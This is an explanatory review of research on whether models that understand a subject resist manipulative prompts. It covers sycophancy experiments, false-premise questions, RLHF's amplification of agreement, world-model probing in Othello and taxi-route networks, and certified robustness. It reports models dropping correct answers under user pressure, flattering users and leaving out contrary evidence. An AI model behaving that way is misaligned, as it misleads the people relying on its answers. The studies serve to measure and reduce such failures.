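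Islam and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both found authority more effective than a statement of the user's belief. Guo and colleagues' models yielded more to "the attending physician" or "a panel of senior economists" than to two other wordings, one that only asked the model to consider an alternative and one that began with "I believe". Both of those wordings were weaker than a flat statement, so this result need not conflict with the one above.

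A flat contradiction also worked best on GPT-5.4 mini in the tests by Pokharel and Agrawal. "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer" made it drop 39% of its right answers about misconceptions, while the other three objections made it drop 13% to 17%. In the conversations by Yang and colleagues, where the user always asserted the wrong answer, adding fallacious arguments or emotional appeals made the models slightly less likely to adopt it. A flat statement may work because a model treats it as one of the facts of the question, whereas "I believe" marks it as an opinion to check.

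Islam and colleagues also tried to restore the correct answers. They took questions on which a model had given way under all five kinds of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. They left the user's claim in place and had the model write only a final answer. This corrected 79.2% of the answers about mathematical figures, which isn't surprising because the reasoning leads straight to the answer. It corrected only 31.4% of the answers about pathology slides, so in about two-thirds of those cases the model was given its own correct reasoning and still answered wrongly. However, the pathology questions were yes-or-no, and a model that was guessing would have passed the initial screening half the time.

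Older models show similar patterns in longer conversations. University of Arizona News (2026) describes a study by Marvin Slepian and colleagues of seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. All seven were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics, which is consistent with uncertainty making models yield. Some also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the easiest to persuade, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret.

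### Questions that assume something false

A user can also build the false claim into the question, as in the version of the ice question that asks why the glass overflows. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions and requests of five strengths, from neutrally asking whether the claim was true to demanding an article with evidence for it. Models with reasoning switched on were 2 to 11 points more accurate overall than the same models without it, but they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the demand was strongest.

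In some of these failures, the model may have been following instructions, because a person who asks for a one-sided article may know that it is one-sided. The researchers read 240 responses in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning, and in 43% it had selected supporting facts, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. The omissions are the most relevant to whether understanding a subject is enough to resist manipulative prompts about it, since a model can leave out contrary evidence only if it has some.

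Models differ widely in how often they object to nonsensical questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results on BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of them, GPT-5.4 to 48%, and GPT-4o-mini to 2%. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model than many of its rivals, objected to 13%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to try to solve whatever they receive. That would also fit the success of reasoning on logic puzzles, which have solutions.

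The set contains no sensible questions, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested methods for catching false premises, many of which list a question's assumptions and check each one. The methods that did better on questions with false premises tended to do worse on sound questions, because they also rejected true assumptions. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions about cancer without outside sources, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones.

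Wang and colleagues also read 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. If each question made one assumption and Gemini's rates on cancer held, it would challenge 12 of the 13 false premises and 58 of the 87 true ones. When the results were weighted by how often false premises occur, simply asking the model the question worked best overall. Rejecting false premises is therefore evidence of knowledge only if the model also accepts true ones.

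### How approval training teaches deference

Models defer partly because developers train them on human judgements of which answers are better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became too flattering.

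Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training turns such a preference into behaviour. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Raters compare pairs of responses, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r. In the usual version, the chance that raters prefer response y to response y′ is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

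If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(βr)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. In this example, training multiplies the odds of agreeing with a false claim by 1.5 to the power β. With β = 5, a model that used to agree 20% of the time would agree 65% of the time, while one that used to agree 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore have a large effect, but mainly where the model was unsure to begin with.

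Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user who suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Approval training can therefore teach a model to correct users as well as to defer to them. The researchers suspect that raters reward agreement partly because they share the user's misconception. If so, the problem should be worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses.

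This mechanism only changes which of the available responses the model is likely to give, so the model doesn't have to lose any knowledge of the subject.

### People who know better

People also fail to use what they know, which psychologists call knowledge neglect. The best-known case is the Moses illusion, in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, in which people answered 52.3% of such questions as if the name were right. The experimenters had warned them that some questions might be distorted, so the participants weren't just being polite about a mistake. The figure fell to 26.5% when participants instead judged statements as true or false and the wrong name came first.

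The illusion depends on how similar the wrong word is to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives the example of a question about Snoopy, the dog from the *Peanuts* comic strip. People are more likely to notice the mistake if the question calls Snoopy a mouse than if it calls him a cat. They seem to accept a partial match with what they remember.

Early language models made similar mistakes. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a version of GPT-3 answered 72% of such questions without correcting the false claim. One question asked who designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid". The paper notes that answering "Gaudí" is a sign of the illusion only if the respondent knows that the church is in Barcelona.

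Repetition can also override knowledge. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Psychologists long assumed that this happens only when people don't know the answer, and according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, many experiments have therefore used statements whose truth participants were unlikely to know. Fazio and colleagues tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) and concluded that repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who know the answer. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes one of their experiments, in which participants judged 176 statements. Half were about things most people know, such as which ocean is the largest, and half of the 176 had appeared in an earlier phase.

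Fazio and colleagues compared two explanations. Let k be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, f the chance that they rely on how familiar a statement feels, and g the chance that they guess "true" if they do neither. If people check their knowledge first, the chance that they call a familiar false statement true is

(1 − k) × (f + (1 − f)g)

If familiarity comes first, the chance is

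f + (1 − f)(1 − k)g

With k = 0.9, f = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the first formula gives 6% and the second 24%. Even if k = 1, meaning the person could always retrieve the fact, the second gives 20%, because the person sometimes doesn't look for it. The second formula fitted the data better. A quick "true" in an experiment shows that knowing a fact and using it are separate steps, but not that the person has come to believe the statement.

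Repetition seems to matter less for models. In the conversations Yang and colleagues studied, 84% of the wrong answers and other positions that models still endorsed at the end had first appeared right after the user's first push.

### Whether a model that yields ever understood

Someone who thinks understanding is sufficient for resistance can reply that a model that yields never fully understood. If understanding includes using the domain model under pressure, this is true by definition, but then no experiment on yielding could count against sufficiency. It would also be impossible to conclude from a model's answers to plain questions that it would resist pressure, even if it handled many altered versions of the ice question. People would have to see whether a user could talk it out of the right answer.

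The reply also sets a standard that people fail. It implies that a participant who says Moses took two of each animal does not understand the story of the ark, even if they can retell it correctly a minute later. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) separates competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. It uses the Moses illusion and other human biases to warn against concluding from isolated failures that a system lacks an ability. Anyone who accepts this for people but not for models needs to explain the difference.

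A weaker version of the reply is that models yield because their understanding is shallow. This version is testable, and much of the evidence supports it. Models yield more when their answers vary, when the topic is obscure and when they can't solve the puzzle. But shallow understanding doesn't easily explain why Qwen yielded most in the language it answered best, or why models still got most of the pathology questions wrong after their own correct reasoning was restored.

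Most of these experiments also show only that a model can produce the right answer, which it may have memorised. The logic puzzles come closest to testing understanding, since solving one requires working out how the clues constrain each other. Models that could solve a puzzle rarely gave in to false claims about it.

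## Whether models hold a picture of the subject and use it

A model that correctly predicts that the glass of fresh water won't overflow may have reasoned from density or memorised the answer. Counting correct answers doesn't always show which, so researchers look for a domain model in other ways. Some examine a network's internal activity, or change it and observe the effect on the output. Others collect thousands of outputs and reconstruct the world in which all of them would be correct.

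### Reading and changing internal activity

At each layer, the model's internal state for a word is a long list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ. A linear probe tries to recover a fact about the world from that list by giving each number a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

To build a probe for the ice question, researchers would record the model's internal states for thousands of prompts about liquids of known density, then adjust the probe's weights until its score matched the density. They would then test the probe on new prompts. If the score still matched, the states would carry information about density.

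That wouldn't show that the model uses the information. A prompt about sea water contains words that indicate the density, and even an untrained network carries some information about those words from layer to layer. Researchers therefore often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. A stronger test is the intervention proposed earlier for the ice question, which sets the state to its salt-water value and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

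The best-known early case is a network that learned Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, such as "A4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The game has far too many possible sequences for a network to memorise. Using probes, they could read the contents of the squares from the network's internal state. When they altered that state to change the contents of a square, the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board.

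Their probes were small neural networks themselves, so the probes, rather than the Othello network, might have computed the board state. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by showing that a linear probe is enough if it looks for "my discs" and "your discs" instead of black and white ones. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

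### Streets that don't exist

Predicting legal moves in a game is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the column has room left. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random moves legally in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

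Vafa and colleagues' stronger test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. A model that tracks the situation should do so, because any continuation that is legal after one sequence is also legal after the other. They call this "compression", because the model has to treat many histories as one.

They applied the test to networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N", "NW" and "E", and the network learned to predict the next turn. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were legal. The first network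 also found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

On the compression test, however, the two networks trained on shortest routes scored 10% and 5%, and the one trained on random routes scored 50%. The weakness was clearer when Vafa and colleagues forced detours. They replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and the share of valid trips fell from 99% to 66%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so about a third of the trips would have included at least one forced turn, and almost all of those trips must have failed.

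Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the outputs implied. They sampled 6,400 trips from a network and had a program add streets to a blank map until it allowed every trip. The program used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a trip would otherwise be impossible. Even for the network that had learned from random routes, the map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Random errors can't fully explain this, because when the researchers inserted them into correct trips at the same rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan.

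The same tests complicate the Othello results. A network trained on randomly generated games scored 98% on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0%. With detours at 10% of moves, the network trained on random games still produced valid games 97% of the time, and the other only 5%. Championship players avoid bad moves, so the network trained on their games had seen a much narrower range of positions. A large language model can have the same weakness. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but scored only 21% on compression when different clues left the same possibilities open.

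### The taxi network from the inside

The network may output an impossible street because its map is wrong, or because it loses its place on a good map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal states of the network trained on random routes and found a good map.

Researchers averaged the model's internal states for each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which left one characteristic pattern, u, per intersection. By comparing the model's current state with these patterns at layer 18, they could identify the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

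To test whether the network used this information, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. While the taxi was at X, they changed the internal state h to

h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

If the network relied on its record of the taxi's location, it should now make the move that was right from T. It did so in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 0% with no change and 8% with patterns for random intersections.

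The network had also learned how the intersections connect. The researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection, supplied a move and watched which pattern grew most. For 77% of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection. Another part of the internal state represented the direction to the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but often failed to reach distant destinations.

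The errors arose because the network stores over 4,500 patterns in a small part of its internal state, so they overlap. When the signal for the true location is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network then makes a move that would be legal from that intersection. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 5.4% of the map-drawing test but about 0.1% of positions on routes like those in the network's training.

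Adding the correct location pattern after every move raised the share of trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of successful trips in the hardest detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. Some failures remained, so either this repair was incomplete or the network has problems besides losing track of its location. Beckmann and colleagues also checked pairs of routes that had failed the compression test. In all 94, the network's internal state correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. The error came later, so a low compression score doesn't prove that the network lacks a map.

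The results differ for networks trained on shortest routes. The table shows, in per cent, the internal measurements by Beckmann and colleagues together with the detour results of Vafa and colleagues.

| Training routes | Intersections reliably identified inside | Next intersections recovered inside | Valid trips with random turns 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7 | 23.5 | 8 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 17.1 | 12.2 | 3 |
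| Random | 99.6 | 89.2 | 100 |

This supports the view that a model needs a picture of its subject to be robust, at least to detours. The shortest-route networks did almost perfectly on ordinary trips without much of a map, but failed as soon as a trip included a detour. However, this evidence comes from only three networks, and the one with the good map also learned from about 30 times as many routes as the first.

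The comparison also shows how much a probe's result depends on the scoring. Vafa and colleagues had reported that a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time even in the shortest-route network. That figure averages over positions on trips, so intersections that taxis rarely pass count for little. The 12.7% in the table is the share of all intersections that the probe identified with at least 90% accuracy.

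There is less support for the idea that a domain model is sufficient. The network with the good map still failed on many of the hardest detours. A smaller network with a comparable map completed 77.5% of them, because it lost track of its position about a third as often. Beckmann and Queloz had already argued that language models run several mechanisms side by side. If so, finding a domain model inside a language model doesn't show that the domain model produced a particular answer.

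### Predicting orbits without forces

Some of the same researchers who ran the street-map study turned to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict the paths of planets, then asked whether it had learned Newton's mechanics. Their method was to retrain the network briefly on many small, artificial datasets and see what kinds of rules it picked up most readily. A network that already represents the masses m₁ and m₂ of two bodies and the distance r between them should quickly learn to calculate the force

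F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The network predicted orbits well but failed to apply Newton's law when the task changed to forces. It behaved as if it had learned a separate rule of thumb for each task.

That is good evidence against a Newtonian domain model, but not against every model of orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and someone who knows only Kepler's laws can predict where Mars will be. The training task never required the network to calculate a force. Retraining also tests what a network learns next, not how it produced its original predictions.

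The study also found that networks tend to group situations with the same legal next moves, even if they differ in other ways. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, which could still tell the intersections within a group apart. Although the grouping looks like a shortcut, it made the network more robust. If the network confuses two intersections with the same exits, its next move is still legal, and it can often recover its place from its record of earlier positions.

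### Explaining a rule and applying it

Researchers can't inspect the internals of most commercial models, so they often compare how a model uses the same concept in different tasks. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. An exam is valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

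In the paper's notation, f*(x) is the right verdict on an example x, and f(x) is the verdict of whoever takes the exam. A "keystone" is a set of questions that a person could answer all correctly only if their f matched f* on every example. A model has Potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages, if its f matches f* on the keystone but differs from it on some other example.

The researchers used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had them classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

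The first of these figures is double the models' error rate. Classifying was a yes-or-no task, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate so that 1 would mean guessing. The models got about 27.5% of these questions wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse. It then halves all three columns, but the paper doubled only the yes-or-no rate, so the models did fail about 40% of the generating and editing tasks.

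The post's other objections are stronger. The study had no human comparison group, and students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Some of the tasks were also hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. In the literature tasks, for example, a model might have to produce a slant rhyme while also using dialogue, writing about friendship and including the word "gravity". For psychological biases, the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists about a stranger's Reddit post.

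Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, avoid most of these problems by having programs check the answers. Their test uses puzzles with coloured grids, in which a few examples show how to turn one grid into another. The standard task is to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. PotARCin adds five more:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- sort valid pairs of grids from invalid ones
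- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid

Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63% to 89% of the standard puzzles but passed all five additional tasks on 21% to 58%. Requiring five passes explains some of this drop, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five 44% of the time. On 50 new puzzles, which the models can't have seen in training, the range was 1% to 8%.

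A model that fails one of these tasks might be applying a different rule that also fits the examples. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing wrong answers with the model's own program, in cases where the program worked on the original puzzle. About 79% of the wrong answers contradicted the program, so most of the mistakes were real inconsistencies.

It is less clear that the models find it especially hard to apply what they can explain. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything, trying each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single task five times exposed one in 20.2%. Repeating the same kind of question therefore reveals most of the unreliability, much as it did in Google DeepMind's test of elementary questions. A model may break a rule it has stated correctly, but this doesn't show that it never had the rule.

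### Instructions for invented languages

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. On the strongest version of this view, patterns in which words occur together explain everything a model writes. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this version with descriptions of invented languages whose rules clash with ordinary text. They gave the models no examples of correct output, so a model that only continued familiar patterns should get the answers wrong.

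Some tasks distinguished between using a feature and merely mentioning it in the prompt. Others required the model to ignore similarities in meaning that normally matter, or to preserve the relationships between words while translating them into a very different form. The researchers collected 50 answers per rule from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with reasoning on and with reasoning off. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. A few translations matched the answer key exactly.

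These results are hard to explain with word patterns alone, because those patterns made the right answers unlikely. But following a rule stated in the prompt requires less than a domain model, which must also supply relations the prompt leaves out. The ice question, for example, leaves out the fact that floating objects displace their own weight. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models sometimes use abstractions based on meaning.

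They also report that familiar wording still strongly constrained what the models wrote, and suggest that models may have trouble controlling which kind of pattern determines their output, even when they have the knowledge they need. In related work, Lepori and colleagues (2026), whom Beckmann and colleagues cite, found that models can build a representation from information in the prompt and then fail to use it.

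### Facts that a model stores but can't retrieve

The rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and many took it to mean that models store facts in only one direction.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in response to at least one of two prompts containing the passage that leads up to it in the original article. It counted the fact as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. The model had to be right more than half the time to pass each prompt or question.

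GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without test-time reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. The definitions account for part of this gap. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each prompt, it would store 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴). Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller.

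The findings on reversed questions are more convincing. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the order was reversed. But reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder for any of the models, and were easier for nine of them. The models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce, so they must have stored some link in both directions. Test-time reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. But reasoning takes time and computing power, and Calderon and Yona (2026) note in a Google Research post that it remains unclear when a model should use it.

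Rare facts showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from obscure pages. This suggests another reason why users can more easily talk models out of the truth on obscure topics. The model may hold the right answer but have trouble retrieving it.

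Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the article's wording with more natural versions and found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 statistical tests. But they tried only two phrasings of each question, and neither contained a false claim.

Some probes can separate true statements from false ones by the internal states the statements produce in a model, so probing might be a more direct way to find out what the model knows. Calderon and colleagues relied on behaviour, partly because they could not see inside commercial models and partly because it is still unclear how reliable internal measures are. One of the papers they cite on this point, by Patrick Haller and colleagues (2025), found that typing errors and rewording made true and false statements much harder to separate. Either the model's signal for truth depends on familiar wording, or the probes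 relied on surface cues. In both cases, a probe that works on plain statements may fail on manipulative prompts.

### Where a false claim takes over

A user's false claim might prevent a model from reaching the right answer, or the model might reach it internally and then switch to the user's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Keyu Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined which answer each layer favoured and found that the preference for the user's answer emerged in the late layers. The paper describes this as an override of what the model had learned. However, an early layer that favours the right answer shows only that the answer was available, not whether the model memorised or calculated it.

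Reasoning text offers a second kind of evidence. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models challenge faulty assumptions in requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses (21%) from seven reasoning models, the reasoning text contained an objection to a faulty premise that the final answer did not mention. The models had evidently detected the problem in these cases. But reasoning text is output, not a record of a model's internal activity, and a doubt that appears there may not have influenced the answer.

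Neither study tracked a domain model through the conversation the way Beckmann and colleagues tracked the taxi's location through its detours. To do this for the ice question, researchers would have to track the internal state that represents the liquid's density while a user insisted that the glass overflows. If the state faded, they could strengthen it, as with the taxi, and see whether the right answer came back. If the state stayed strong and the language model still agreed with the user, it would have kept its domain model but stopped using it.

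## Methods that resist manipulation without understanding the subject

The simplest candidate counterexample to the necessity claim is a program that prints "no" to every prompt, since no attacker can change its answer. It even gets four of the five versions of the ice question right, missing only the one with salt water. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a constant program like this as its extreme case.

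A program that always prints "no" can't be manipulated into changing its answer, but it also prints "no" when somebody asks whether ice floats. On pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, it would get half the questions right but never a whole pair. The claim that resisting manipulation requires understanding therefore has to be about systems that are also useful.

### Voting over part of the text

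Some programs come with a proof that small changes in wording can't alter their answers, a property known as certified robustness. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, built one that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. It makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each copy at random, and uses an ordinary classifier to label each copy. The most common label is the program's answer. If an attacker replaces one word, every copy in which that word is hidden stays the same, so its label can't change.

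Take a review of 20 words, with 4 left visible in each copy. There are (20 choose 4) = 4,845 ways to pick the visible words, and 3,876 of them leave out any given word. A replaced word therefore appears in 969 copies, or 20%. If an attacker replaces d words, the share of copies affected is

Δ = 1 − (20 − d choose 4) / (20 choose 4)

In the worst case, every affected copy switches from the right label to a wrong one. The right label is certain to keep its majority if its original share of the votes, p, satisfies

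p − Δ > 0.5

| Words replaced | Copies affected | Original share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Over 70% |
| 2 | 37% | Over 87% |
| 3 | 51% | No share is enough |

Zeng and colleagues use a lower threshold. They multiply Δ by the share of affected copies that originally had the right label, since only those can switch away from it. This is valid in principle, but they estimate that share from randomly chosen words. An attacker would pick the most informative words, and copies that show those words probably get the right label more often than average, so some of the certificates may overstate the model's robustness.

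The method works better for sorting news articles by topic than for classifying film reviews. With 90% of the words hidden, the program sorted 91.1% of news articles correctly, and its certificates covered any replacement of five words in more than half of them. For film reviews, the certificates covered two words at most, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.3%. With 90% of a review hidden, accuracy was no better than chance. The verdict in a review often depends on one or two words, which are hidden in most copies.

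A classifier can earn a certificate with very little knowledge. Suppose it labels a copy "positive" if it sees "funny", "moving", "clever", "beautifully" or "worth", and "negative" otherwise. It receives this 20-word review:

> Everybody with taste will find this film funny, moving, clever, beautifully acted and well worth the price of a ticket.

At least one of the five words is visible in 3,480 of the 4,845 possible copies, or 72%. That is enough to certify the answer "positive" against any one-word replacement. If somebody changes "Everybody" to "Nobody", the review becomes damning, but the certificate guarantees that the program will still call it positive.

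Zeng and colleagues would not count this replacement as an attack, because their definition covers only changes that leave a human reader's label the same. But the calculation does not include that condition, so it protects the old answer against every one-word replacement, including those that make the old answer wrong.

Later versions cover more kinds of change. *CERT-ED* (2024) bases its certificates on edit distance, which also counts additions and deletions. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts the voting method to large language models by swapping words for others with similar meanings. Choosing those words takes some knowledge of English but not of the subject.

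### Ignoring changes that matter

The "Nobody" review is an example of excessive invariance, which means keeping the same answer when the right answer has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), using a program that recognises handwritten digits. A proof guaranteed that, for 87% of test images, the program would still give the right label after any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

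Tramèr and colleagues altered images within that limit to turn one digit into another, then asked 40 people what they saw. On 100 images altered by an algorithm, the program gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, the program agreed with the people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that such small changes never turn one digit into another.

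Other defences had the same effect. On images that an algorithm had altered and people read as a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with the people 51% of the time. Five networks with defences against small changes agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example of how this happens. If a program turns every pixel fully black or white before it classifies the digit, faint specks no longer affect its answer. But faint pen strokes disappear too, so images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical.

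These defences limit how much an input changes, but they measure change in pixels or words, which is a poor guide to whether the input's meaning changes. A perfect measure of distance would put every input closer to all the inputs with the same right answer than to any with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure would be as hard as building a program that solves the whole task. Given the measure and one labelled example of each answer, a program could label any input by finding the nearest example.

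For the ice question, the measure would have to rate the version with "a lump of ice bobbing in it" as closer to the original than the salt-water version, even though the salt-water version differs from the original by a single word. Anyone who could build such a measure for all questions about floating ice could use it to answer those questions.

This result supports the claim that understanding is necessary, but only for systems that must handle every possible change. An imperfect measure, such as a list of synonyms, can take much less computation. The proof also shows only that a perfect measure would solve the task, and a lookup table could do that without understanding the subject.

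### Training on altered examples

Developers can instead train a model on altered examples to teach it which changes matter. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied examples that people had edited slightly to reverse the right answer. In one, two children are eating a pizza, and the model must judge whether it is true that two children are eating something. The editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes the statement false.

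Training on examples in which an editor has changed the verb, and with it the correct answer, teaches the model to use the verb. But if no editor ever changes "two" to "three", the model may learn to ignore numbers. Joshi and He prove, for a simple linear model, that features that determine the answer but are never edited come to look irrelevant. The model can then do worse than one trained without edited examples.

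RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had the same problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on three kinds of edit after training on 1,400 examples.

| Training examples | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Edited by inserting words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Edited by replacing phrases | 76.4 | 77.1 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but hurt it on the other two kinds of edit. The benefits of training on phrase replacement, a broader kind of edit, carried over better. Mixing more kinds of edit, with the total number of examples held fixed, also raised accuracy on a different collection of sentences.

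With this method, human editors supply much of the knowledge about the subject by deciding which words matter, much as the programmers do the thinking for Ned Block's machine. Automating their work is risky. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that a program that alters examples by guessing their most likely context may not produce the intended invariance.

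Results for newer models suggest that training on altered examples sometimes contributes only a small part of a model's robustness. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) measured how much of their score programming models lost on altered prompts. The average loss was 78.2% before any extra training, 12.8% after training on unaltered examples, and 8.2% after training that included altered ones. Training on unaltered examples therefore accounts for about 93% of the improvement. This is what one would expect if robustness comes from understanding, although the training may also have taught the models simpler things, such as the expected format.

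*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) trained models to check mathematical solutions step by step, including valid solutions written in an unusual way. The accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 24.4% to 94.7% on one set of these unusual solutions. The paper attributes such gains to a change in which solutions the models accept, rather than a uniform improvement in their mathematics.

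A model can also produce its own altered examples. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, had one model both write misleading hints for mathematics problems and solve the problems despite them. The reward for a hint was

(success rate without the hint) − (success rate with the hint)

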